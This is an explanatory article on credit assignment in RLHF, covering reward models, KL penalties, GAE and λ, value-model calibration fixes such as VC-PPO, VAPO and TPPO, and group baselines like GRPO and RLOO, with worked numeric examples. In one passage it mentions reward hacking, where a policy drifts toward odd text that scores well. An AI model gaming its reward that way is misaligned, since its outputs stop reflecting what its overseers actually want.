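# Credit assignment and value propagation through learned reward models in RLHF

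## How one score for a finished response becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People compare responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their comparisons to give any response a numerical score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. The method became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats it as one part of a longer "post-training" process, alongside fine-tuning on example answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning in which an automatic check of a math answer or a program replaces the learned score.

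The reward model usually gives one score to the whole response. But the language model produces the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the training algorithm changes the probability of each token, so it needs a rule for how much credit to give each one for the score. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

Suppose a prompt asks whether 91 is prime. The model responds in four chunks, "91 is", "not prime", "it equals", and "7 × 13", and the reward model scores the finished response 1.0. That single score doesn't show how much each chunk contributed. "Not prime" answers the question, but the factors at the end prove it, and a wrong pair would probably have lowered the score. Real training works on tokens, and most of these chunks contain several, but treating each chunk as a single action keeps the arithmetic short.

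### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, using a method that most later work follows. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Hired labelers then ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, so there were far more comparisons than prompts. Finally, the fine-tuned model generated responses to 31,000 unlabeled prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) used the scores to update the model. In reinforcement learning terms, the model being trained is the policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token.

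A reward model is a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number instead of probabilities for the next token. In the usual implementation, which Lambert describes, that number is computed from the network's internal state at the last token of the response, often a special end-of-sequence token. The network processes tokens from left to right, so it has processed the complete response only at that position.

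The Bradley-Terry model turns comparisons into a training target for that number. It assumes that each response has a hidden strength, and that the probability of a judge preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ is the response the labeler chose, $y_r$ is the one the labeler rejected, and $R$ is the reward model's score. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of this probability. Suppose the response about 91 scores 1.0 and another response, "91 is prime", scores 0. The gap of 1.0 corresponds to a 73% chance that a labeler prefers the first, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.31 and the gradient on the scores would be nearly three times as large.

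The predicted probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged. A score of 1.0 therefore has no meaning until a zero point is chosen. The InstructGPT developers shifted their scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0.

This loss doesn't record which part of a response the labeler liked. The labels are noisy even for whole responses, so any scheme that splits the score among tokens also distributes the score's errors among them. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and reward models trained on four groups of labelers predicted a fifth group's preferences with 69.6% accuracy.

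### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

To apply reinforcement learning, we need to define the states, actions and rewards. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) set out the standard token-level formulation in *From r to Q*. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. Appending that token gives the new state. This step is deterministic, so for a given prompt, all the randomness in a response comes from the policy's sampling. The episode ends at the end-of-sequence token or when the response reaches a length limit.

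One can also treat the entire response as a single action with a single reward. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, where one pull brings one payout. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) treats both views as legitimate descriptions of RLHF, and in practice the two get mixed. The InstructGPT paper calls its environment a bandit, yet its developers applied a penalty at every token and trained a second network to make predictions during the response. Rafailov and colleagues call the mixture an "interesting contradiction" because the reward model is trained on comparisons of whole responses, while the optimization runs token by token. Most of the difficulty of credit assignment in RLHF comes from this mismatch, since the update needs a number for each token and the labelers judged only whole responses.

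The usual per-token reward has two ingredients. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, write it as

$$r_t = -\beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\big) + \begin{cases} R(x,y) & \text{at the last token} \\ 0 & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

where $s_t$ is the state before token $y_t$, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. The part with $\beta$ is the KL penalty. It charges the policy for each token that has become more likely than it was under the reference model, and pays a small bonus for a token that has become less likely. Averaged over the policy's own samples the charge is never negative, because the average log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies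 from another. The penalty is there to limit reward hacking, in which the policy drifts toward odd text that happens to score well. InstructGPT used $\beta = 0.02$, and Ivison and colleagues mostly used 0.05.

The score is a terminal reward, meaning that it arrives only at the last token. A response that hits the length limit has no proper last token for the reward model to read, so Ivison and colleagues gave every truncated response a large negative reward, such as −10, instead of a score.

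With $\beta = 0.05$ and some invented log ratios, the response about 91 gets these rewards:

| Chunk | Log ratio to reference | KL term | Score | Reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "91 is" | 0.2 | −0.010 | | −0.010 | 0.920 |
| "not prime" | 1.0 | −0.050 | | −0.050 | 0.930 |
| "it equals" | 0.1 | −0.005 | | −0.005 | 0.980 |
| "7 × 13" | 0.3 | −0.015 | 1.0 | 0.985 | 0.985 |

In this example, training has made "not prime" almost three times as likely as under the reference model. This change is presumably desirable, but the chunk receives the lowest reward of the four. An algorithm that used only the immediate reward would train the model to stop producing it.

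The penalty also adds up over the length of a response. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) points out that this lowers the total reward of longer responses and could keep a model from learning to reason at length. If the average log ratio is 0.01 per token and $\beta$ is 0.05, a 500-token response loses 0.25, a quarter of a score of 1.0, while a 20,000-token response loses 10. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models now switch off the KL penalty, leaving only the terminal reward.

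### Return, value and advantage

The last column of the table holds the return, the sum of the rewards from a given point to the end:

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

Reinforcement learning in other fields often multiplies later rewards by a discount factor below 1 so that they count for less. RLHF normally omits this factor. For example, InstructGPT and the experiments of Ivison and colleagues both gave later rewards full weight.

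Using the return corrects the mistake about "not prime", which now gets 0.930. But all four chunks get roughly the same number because they all precede the same terminal reward. The small differences between them come from the KL penalty and are unrelated to whether 91 is prime.

To separate the chunks one needs to know what would have happened otherwise. The value of an unfinished response is the return to expect if the current policy completes it. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) defines it for the case where the terminal reward is the only one:

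$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R(x,y) \mid s_t\right]$$

One could estimate it by stopping the response at some point, having the policy finish it a thousand times, and averaging the scores. Suppose that, ignoring the KL penalty, the average for the example is 0.5 from the bare prompt and still 0.5 after "91 is", because the policy continues with "not prime" half the time and "prime" the other half. After "not prime", the average rises to 0.9. After "it equals", it falls to 0.8, because the policy must now produce two factors and sometimes produces the wrong ones.

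The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average action at the same point. Because appending a token involves no chance, this comes down to the reward for the action plus the change in value:

$$A_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The value after the last chunk is 0, as no further reward can follow. The four advantages are then:

- "91 is": 0.5 − 0.5 = 0
- "not prime": 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4
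- "it equals": 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1
- "7 × 13": 1.0 + 0 − 0.8 = +0.2

The advantages add up to 0.5, which is the response's score of 1.0 minus the 0.5 expected before the policy produced anything. This difference is divided among the chunks, and a chunk can get negative credit even when the response turns out well.

These numbers feed into the policy gradient, the formula for changing the policy's parameters $\theta$ so that its expected return $J$ goes up:

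$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes action $a_t$ more likely in state $s_t$. The advantage sets how far to move that way, and a negative advantage reverses the direction. Once an update has moved a token's probability more than a set fraction in the direction the advantage favors (20% in InstructGPT), PPO gives no incentive to move it further on that batch.

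Lambert lists several quantities that can replace $A_t$, including the total reward of the whole response, the return from time $t$, and the return minus a baseline, which is any number that depends only on the state. All of these give the same gradient on average. Rewards that came before an action cannot depend on it, so including them only adds noise. A baseline averages out because the probabilities of all possible next tokens always sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero.

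Crediting every token with the full score is therefore correct in expectation. In the example, it would make "it equals" more likely, although that chunk lowered the expected score. In other samples, the policy will follow "it equals" with the wrong factors, and the low score will make the chunk less likely again. With enough samples, these errors cancel. The advantage reduces variance if it can be computed accurately, and Lambert says it has the lowest variance of the listed options. The accuracy condition is important because nobody completes every prefix a thousand times, and an estimated value can have errors that more samples do not cancel.

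### Three ways to assign the credit

The phrase "reward chaining" has no settled definition in the literature. In what follows it means carrying a later reward back to earlier actions, either through predicted values or through sums of step rewards. It covers two of the three broad answers to the question of which chunk earned the 1.0:

- Give every token the same credit, usually the response's score minus the average score of other responses to the same prompt.
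- Predict the value at points along the way and credit each token according to how the prediction changes, as PPO does with a formula called generalized advantage estimation (GAE).
- Create rewards along the way, by dividing the final score among the tokens or by training a model to score intermediate steps.

How much the choice matters depends largely on how many decisions share one score. An ordinary chat reply has a few hundred tokens. In *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a study of real conversations with assistants, replies center around 561 tokens, and *SnowballCost* (2026) reports that the 99th percentile of reply length is below 4,000 tokens in several public chat datasets. InstructGPT capped its responses at about 1,000 tokens.

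Reasoning models produce far more text before they answer. In the four reasoning datasets that *SnowballCost* covers, the 99th percentile of length is between 16,000 and 22,000 tokens, and hard problems go beyond that. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, reports that DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. At that length, a terminal reward of "correct" or "incorrect" covers roughly forty times as many decisions as in a typical chat reply.

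The distance from a token to the final score is even longer for agents, which work through a task over many turns and call tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Zhang cites a software-repair setup with about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. The 32,370 completed agent runs used in *Interlock* (2026) average about 84,000 recorded tokens, 28 turns and 42 tool calls.

Token counts for agents can be misleading because they include tokens the policy did not choose. In the multi-hour programming tasks of *SWE-Marathon* (2026), cumulative input runs from millions to hundreds of millions of tokens, but the model generates only about 0.5% of the total. The rest is mostly instructions and tool output that the software resends with every call, and none of it needs credit. The number of turns is often more informative. Zhang notes that if every action in a failed task receives the same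 blame, one wrong tool call at turn 3 is penalized no more than the dozens of correct actions after it.

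## Passing the score back with a value model

The advantages in the example about 91 came from averaging a thousand completions at each point. PPO avoids sampling so many completions by training a value model, a network that takes the response so far and predicts the remaining return. Lambert describes it as an extra copy of the language model that outputs one number per token. The value model is the fourth large network in a classic PPO setup, alongside the policy, the reference model and the reward model.

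One round of training goes as follows:

1. The policy generates a batch of responses and the reward model scores them.
2. The value model predicts a value at every token of every response.
3. GAE combines the rewards and the predictions into an advantage for each token.
4. PPO updates the policy with these advantages. It also updates the value model, moving its predictions closer to a target computed from the same rewards.

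The value model's loss is the squared difference between prediction and target, averaged over tokens. In the simplest version, the target is the return that followed in that response. One response about 91 might score 1.0 and the next 0, so the target at the prompt varies between the two. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is their mean, 0.5, which is the value. If there is a KL penalty, both the returns and the predictions include the penalties still to come.

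### What λ changes

GAE starts from the one-step error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

This is the earlier formula for the advantage, with predictions in place of true values. Because the predictions are not exact, GAE also adds the errors at later tokens, and each step further away brings another factor of λ, a number between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

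Software computes this from the last token backwards, since $\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda \hat{A}_{t+1}$.

In the example of the response about 91, the final score is 1.0, with no KL penalty and no discount. If the value model predicts 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8 before the four chunks, three of these predictions match the averages from the earlier example. The prediction after "not prime" is too low, because the average there was 0.9.

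| Chunk | Predicted value before it | One-step error | Advantage, λ = 1 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "91 is" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.456 | 0 |
| "not prime" | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.481 | 0.3 |
| "it equals" | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0 |
| "7 × 13" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

At λ = 1, the predictions in between cancel out, and each chunk gets the final score minus the predicted value just before it. "91 is" gets as much credit as "not prime", although it made no difference to the outcome. At λ = 0, a chunk gets credit only for the change in prediction it caused, so the credit goes to "not prime" and "7 × 13". But the wrong prediction now affects two chunks. "Not prime" gets 0.3 instead of 0.4, and "it equals" gets 0 instead of −0.1.

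Choosing λ means trading noise against bias. At λ = 1, the prediction at a token serves only as a baseline, so its errors average out, but the credit for "91 is" depends on everything the policy happened to sample afterwards. Lowering λ removes some of that noise but brings in predictions at later tokens, whose errors do not average out.

In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) make the trade visible by writing GAE in an equivalent form, as a weighted average of estimates that each use real rewards for some number of steps and a prediction for the rest. For "91 is" at λ = 0.95, the estimates that look one, two and three chunks ahead get weights of 5%, 4.8% and 4.5%. The actual score gets the remaining 86%, which is why the column for 0.95 looks so much like the column for 1. Lambert calls 0.95 a common default for language models, but its effect is much more drastic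 over a few hundred tokens than the mild one it has over four actions.

### How the final reward fades

The final reward reaches a token with a weight of λ raised to the power of the token's distance from the end of the reply. At λ = 0.95, the weight is about 0.006 after 100 tokens, which *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan et al., 2025) calls effectively zero, and about 7 × 10⁻¹² after 500. The advantage at the start of an ordinary chat reply therefore contains practically none of the reply's score.

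This would be harmless if the value model were exact. The predicted value would jump at "not prime", the chunk would get its credit from that jump, and the final reward would add no further credit. But standard PPO trains the value model toward its old prediction plus the GAE advantage, so the reward's share of that target also shrinks by a factor of λ per token.

Suppose an untrained value model predicts 0.5 at every token of a 1,000-token response, and the response scores 1.0. Only the last one-step error differs from zero. The target is 1.0 at the last token, 0.503 at 100 tokens earlier, and almost exactly the 0.5 the model already predicts over the first 800 tokens. The update raises the predictions near the end, and in the next round those higher predictions raise the targets for the tokens before them.

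The weights in GAE add up to 1/(1 − λ), which is 20 at λ = 0.95, so the signal moves back roughly 20 tokens per update. It needs about 50 updates to cross 1,000 tokens and more than 1,000 updates to cross a 23,000-token reasoning response. Meanwhile, the policy changes, and the correct values change with it. These estimates are rough because all positions share the network's parameters, so learning at one position can shift predictions elsewhere. Still, the signal that reaches the early tokens has passed through a long series of predictions and includes their errors.

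### A value model that starts out wrong

Lambert reports that InstructGPT set the standard for initializing the value model, which is to copy the reward model's weights. The alternative is to start from the fine-tuned language model and attach a new output layer. The reward model seems a natural starting point because it also takes in text and outputs one number, but ordinary reward model training uses only the number at the last token. It therefore doesn't make the output at an unfinished response match the score that the finished response will get. A later section describes reward models that are also trained to do this.

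In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) traced a serious failure to this choice. They trained the open model Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics with λ = 0.95 and a value model copied from a reward model. Almost as soon as training began, responses became much shorter and accuracy fell. A reward bias toward short text was an unlikely cause, because the reward came from a rule-based verifier that checked only the final answer, giving 1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong. The researchers then plotted the advantages against token position and found that they were systematically higher for earlier tokens.

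One explanation is that a reward model gives lower scores to less complete text. When it is used as a value model, its predictions start too low and rise toward the right level as the text fills in. GAE credits each rise to the token just before it.

For example, suppose the policy's expected final score on some prompt is 0.5 at every point in a response, and one four-chunk response scores exactly 0.5. No chunk deserves credit or blame. If the copied value model predicts 0, 0.2, 0.35 and 0.45 before the four chunks, the one-step errors are 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. At λ = 0.95, the advantages are 0.48, 0.29, 0.15 and 0.05. Every chunk of this average response gets credit, and the first gets more than nine times as much as the last.

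One likely way this shortens responses is through a routine step in the software. Lambert's sample code subtracts the batch's mean advantage to make training more stable. The mean here is 0.24, so the last two chunks get negative advantages, and the update makes the later part of the response less likely.

Yuan and colleagues made two fixes to PPO and named the result VC-PPO, for value-calibrated PPO. The first is value pretraining, in which they sampled responses from the frozen policy and trained the value model on the actual returns before updating the policy. The second is to compute the value model's targets with λ = 1, so the final reward reaches every token at full strength, while keeping a lower λ for the policy's advantages to limit noise.

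With a context of 8,000 tokens, PPO scored 5.6% on AIME and VC-PPO scored 41.9%. With 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 38.9% for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no value model and gives all tokens of a response the same credit. GRPO was slightly ahead on GPQA, a set of science questions. The paper's introduction reports a rise on AIME from 5.6% to 49.0%, but this compares PPO at 8,000 tokens with VC-PPO at 16,000.

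The ablations, in which the researchers removed or varied one part at a time, were all at 8,000 tokens. With the value model's λ fixed at 1, they tried four settings for the policy:

| λ for the policy's advantages | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 |
| 1.0 | 29.4 |

GRPO, which has no value model, scored 35.8 at this length, better than training with a value model used only as a baseline. Using a value model beat GRPO only when the model's predictions also affected how credit was divided within a response.

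Yuan and colleagues also argue that using a different λ for the value model adds no bias to the policy's update. This is true of the prediction that GAE subtracts at the current token, but the predictions at later tokens remain in the sum, and errors in them bias the update whenever the policy's λ is below 1. The two-λ scheme helps by improving the predictions, but it still relies on them being accurate.

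### Tying λ to the length of the response

A fixed λ reaches back the same number of tokens in a response of 200 tokens and in one of 20,000. VAPO, which came from the same company a month later, keeps both of VC-PPO's repairs and makes the policy's λ depend on the response length $l$:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

The sum of the weights, 1/(1 − λ), is then $\alpha l$, a constant share of the response length $l$. Yue and colleagues set α to 0.05, so the reach is 5% of the length. This gives the usual λ of 0.95 for a response of 400 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 tokens, and 0.998 for 10,000 tokens. At 10,000 tokens, the reach is 500 tokens, compared with 20 if λ stayed at 0.95.

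On AIME 2024, again with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a verifier, VAPO scored 60 where plain PPO scored 5. Three repeated runs all peaked at 60 or 61. DAPO, a refined form of GRPO, had scored 50 on the same base model. VAPO includes seven changes to PPO, and Yue and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| Version | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60 |
| Without value pretraining | 11 |
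| Without separate λ for policy and value model | 33 |
| Without length-dependent λ | 45 |
| Without the wider upper limit on probability changes | 46 |
| Without equal weighting of all tokens in the batch | 53 |
| Without the extra imitation of correct responses | 54 |
| Without repeated sampling of each prompt | 55 |
| Plain PPO | 5 |

The three largest losses come from removing the three changes to the value model and λ. Without value-model pretraining, the run collapsed, as plain PPO had. This pretraining also takes little compute, since VAPO used only 50 steps.

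The length-dependent formula does little to stop the reward from fading over a long response. Wei and colleagues show that the reward's weight at the first token approaches $e^{-1/\alpha}$ as responses get longer, which is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ with α = 0.05. Early tokens in VAPO therefore still get nearly all their credit through predicted values, and the formula only keeps the number of handovers from growing with response length.

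How well such heavy reliance on predictions works depends partly on how many responses go into each update. Wei and colleagues compared α = 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5, for which the first token's weight on the final reward is at least 0.00005, 0.14 and 0.51. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on math problems, in batches of 4 to 4,096 responses. At 4 and 16 responses, the best PPO version beat GRPO by about two to three points. From 1,024 responses upward, GRPO beat the version with α = 0.1 but only tied with the other two. Larger batches reduce noise but not bias, so the version with the most bias loses its advantage first. Their value models also received the reference answer as an input, which is an unusual advantage. An ordinary value model would probably make larger errors, and a low α would probably do more harm.

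In simulated control tasks, the same researchers found almost no difference between α = 1.5 and λ = 1, whereas Yuan and colleagues lost 12 points when they raised λ from 0.99 to 1. The drop in performance from using λ = 1 evidently varies a good deal between setups, so λ = 1 is worth testing in each new one.

### Accurate on average, flat within the response

The fixes described so far all train the value model with λ = 1, so every token in a response has the same target, the final score. This stops the fading, but two studies from autumn 2026 found that the resulting predictions barely change within a response.

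In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared a value model's predictions with the average results of many sampled completions, a method that takes more compute. They stopped 64 responses at 19 points each and had the policy finish every prefix between 128 and 256 times. The averages often jumped from one point to the next, while the value model's predictions stayed nearly level. The researchers call this value flattening. VinePPO, covered in the next section, uses such averages for training.

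They trace it partly to the loss. If $v_t$ is the prediction at token $t$, $\bar v$ the mean prediction over the response and $R$ the final score, then

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2$$

The last term is the variance of the predictions within the response, so the loss penalizes any variation. In the running example, the predictions 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8 have a loss of 0.145 against the score of 1.0. Predicting their mean, 0.65, at all four points would lower the loss to 0.1225. With unlimited data, this pressure toward equal predictions would disappear, because responses that fail would counteract it and the true values would have the lowest loss overall. But a real value model gets only a few responses per prompt. Neighboring prefixes also differ by a single token, so their gradients are nearly alike and thousands of them push the network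 in the same direction.

Li and colleagues propose a remedy, SP³O, which computes the value loss at only three points, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the response, with a fourth at 95% for long responses. Across seven math benchmarks, the average for a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 37.6 to 45.6, against 39.3 for GRPO. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 48.5 to 50.5. The position of the points mattered, since choosing three at random gave 36.6, slightly worse than using every token.

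*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an October paper with several of the same authors, tested whether the predictions of PPO's value model move in the right direction between neighboring points in a response, spaced a tenth of its length apart. The direction was right 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, so training left the value model no better than chance. In one response, the false statement "The only solution is x=0" cut the chance of success by 99 percentage points, while the value model predicted a rise of about 4. At λ = 1, the difference between the advantages of two adjacent tokens is exactly the change in predicted value, so if that change has the wrong direction, the two tokens are ranked in the wrong order.

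TPPO, short for tracking-value PPO, changes what the value model outputs. It applies when the score is either right or wrong, so that the value is a probability of success. By Bayes' rule, each token then shifts the log-odds of success, $\log\frac{V}{1-V}$, by a simple amount:

$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} - \log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)} = \log\frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{right})}{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{wrong})}$$

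The fraction on the right is how often the token appears in correct responses divided by how often it appears in incorrect ones. With the true values from the example, "not prime" raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9. It appears in 90% of the correct responses and 10% of the incorrect ones, a ratio of 9, which adds 2.2 to the log-odds. "It equals" lowers the chance from 0.9 to 0.8, which subtracts 0.8 from the log-odds.

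An ordinary value model computes each prediction separately. TPPO's value model outputs an increment for each token, adds up the increments so far, and converts the sum into a probability. Training still uses only the final outcome, with the standard binary cross-entropy loss, and needs no extra samples. Each increment affects every later prediction, so its gradient sums the errors at all those positions. The model can represent a lasting jump in value with one large increment, while an ordinary value model would have to shift thousands of separate predictions.

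Wang and colleagues report that a 4-billion-parameter model trained with TPPO had an average math score of 41.6, compared with 34.6 for PPO and 35.4 for GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 45.9 with TPPO, 37.5 with PPO, and 38.5 with GRPO. Training PPO's ordinary value model with the cross-entropy loss produced part of the gain. When they kept the running sum but trained it with squared error, the run deteriorated early.

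It is less clear that better credit within responses explains these gains. When the researchers held the policy fixed and changed only the value model, the share of correct directions rose from 50.7% to 52.7%, which is still close to chance. They also report that the sign of the advantage was right 15 to 20 points more often after the first checkpoint. But with a right-or-wrong score, any prediction strictly between 0 and 1 gives the advantage the right sign, and TPPO's final step always produces such a prediction. The sign's accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well the model tells tokens apart.

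In the same experiments, VAPO scored 32.0 and 37.6, no better than plain PPO. This does not contradict the earlier results, because the PPO baseline here already used λ = 1 for everything and so did not have the fading reward that VAPO is designed to fix, and because no response in training exceeded 8,192 tokens.

None of these studies used a reward model trained on human preferences. But the fading reward comes from GAE and the bad start from the copied weights, so both problems should also appear in RLHF. TPPO does not apply directly, because a reward model's score can be any number and has no log-odds. These difficulties may help explain why PPO-style methods "have fallen out of favor" for language models (*Bringing Value Models Back*, 2026).

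### Signs to watch in a run

Most of these faults can be seen before they damage the policy, and the first thing to check is the value loss during pretraining. Yuan and colleagues saw it drop quickly while the predictions moved into the right range, then decline slowly as the model learned which tokens help. Stopping after the first stage is too early, but longer pretraining is not always better. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, AIME accuracy was 20.6 with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150.

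The value model's loss should measure the distance between its predictions and the actual returns. If the targets used λ = 0.95, an untrained model that predicted 0.5 everywhere would have almost no loss on a long response, because nearly all its targets would be almost equal to its own predictions.

Explained variance puts the same information on a fixed scale:

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}$$

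Here $G$ is the actual return and $V$ is the prediction. An explained variance of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model does no better than a constant. Even exact value estimates give an explained variance below 1, because the outcome is still undetermined for much of the response, so the trend is more informative than the level. Explained variance can also be high when the predictions barely change within a response, because a model can achieve most of it by recognizing which prompts are easy. Li and colleagues found that PPO's value model got better at telling good responses from bad ones during training, while its predictions varied less within each response. They therefore also track the share of the predictions' total variance that lies within responses.

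A poorly initialized value model shows up in the first batch if you plot the average advantage against token position. The advantage measures a token against the policy's average, so with accurate values it should average about zero at every position. Yuan and colleagues instead found that the average started high and fell at later positions, a pattern that disappeared after value pretraining. The plot should use the advantages before the batch mean is subtracted, because subtracting it would hide an error that affects all positions equally.

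A drop in response length is the easiest sign of a value model problem to monitor, but it is the last to appear. Length can also fall for harmless reasons, such as a reward model that prefers brief answers. If the reward doesn't depend on length, as with a verifier, a sharp drop in the first steps together with falling accuracy suggests that the value model is at fault. The policy has already changed by then, so it is safer to return to the starting checkpoint and pretrain the value model before trying again.

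## Deciding whether one credit for the whole response is enough

Every fix in the previous section keeps the value model. Dropping it and giving every token in a response the same credit takes less compute. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argued for this approach when PPO was still the standard method for RLHF. It took the bandit view from the first section, treating the whole response as a single action, because only finished responses get a score.

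"Back to Basics" (Ahmadian et al., 2024) argues that gradient estimates are less noisy in RLHF than in other reinforcement learning. Training in games often starts from a random policy, while RLHF starts from a fine-tuned language model that puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so destructive updates are less likely. In the paper's PPO runs, clipping, which is meant to prevent such updates, affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and turning it off did not hurt performance.

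With a single final score, treating the response as one action or as many gives exactly the same basic gradient. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

Multiplying the whole response's gradient by the score multiplies every token's gradient by that same score. *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (Jang, 2026) makes this point while correcting Jang's earlier claim that treating each token as a separate action is noisier. The important distinction is whether tokens in the same response get different credit.

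### A baseline from the other responses

REINFORCE, the oldest policy gradient method, multiplies the gradient of a response by its score minus a baseline. Without a value model, the baseline has to come from somewhere else, and the usual source is other responses to the same prompt. Ahmadian and colleagues used REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which samples $k$ responses and compares each one with the average of the others. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

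$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j, \qquad A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose the policy answers the question about 91 four times:

| Response | Score | Average of the others | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "91 is not prime, it equals 7 × 13" | 1.0 | 0.33 | +0.67 | +1.21 |
| "91 is not prime, 7 divides it" | 0.8 | 0.40 | +0.40 | +0.73 |
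| "91 is not prime, it equals 3 × 31" | 0.2 | 0.60 | −0.40 | −0.73 |
| "91 is prime" | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −1.21 |

Every token in a response gets the number in that response's row. "Not prime" is correct in the third response, but it gets −0.40 because the factors that follow are wrong.

Subtracting the group average of 0.5 gives 0.5, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.5. This is three quarters of the RLOO credit in every row, so changing the learning rate would make up for the difference between the two baselines. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. If the four scores were 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49, GRPO would give the best and worst responses +1.41 and −1.41, more than in the table, for a difference that is probably noise in the reward model. A verifier that gives only 0 or 1 never produces such near-ties, and if all responses get the same score, the credit is zero. Wei and colleagues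 left out the division in their main control experiments because it can overweight uninformative groups, especially when rewards are continuous. This is a good reason to leave it out with a learned reward model too.

### How the noise grows with length

Equal credit gives the right gradient on average, for the reasons given in the first section. *DeepSeekMath* and RLOO do not need to assume that the true reward arrives at the end. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) proves that even if people's real preferences were a sum of unknown per-token rewards, a score for the whole response would give an unbiased gradient. But an unbiased estimate can still be imprecise, so the theorem does not fully support the title's claim.

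Suppose a phrase such as "let me check" has no effect on the outcome. If half the responses score 1 and half score 0, with a baseline of 0.5, each appearance of the phrase gets a credit of +0.5 or −0.5 at random. After 100 appearances in separate responses, the average credit is typically within about 0.05 of zero. A long response contains thousands of tokens that don't affect the outcome, and each adds random noise to the update.

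Jang splits the variance of the gradient into one term for each token and one covariance for each pair of tokens. A response of $T$ tokens has $T(T-1)/2$ pairs, so he concludes that the noise could grow with the square of the length in the worst case. *COPC* (2026) derives the same split for responses of random length. Wei and colleagues prove a tighter bound for rewards between 0 and 1. The gradient of a token's log-probability averages to zero given the text before it, so the gradients at different tokens are uncorrelated. The expected squared size of their sum therefore grows only in proportion to length, if the typical gradient of a single token stays bounded. Multiplying the sum by a reward between 0 and 1 cannot increase its size. A reward model's score can exceed 1, but the same argument works as long as the score's range does not grow with length.

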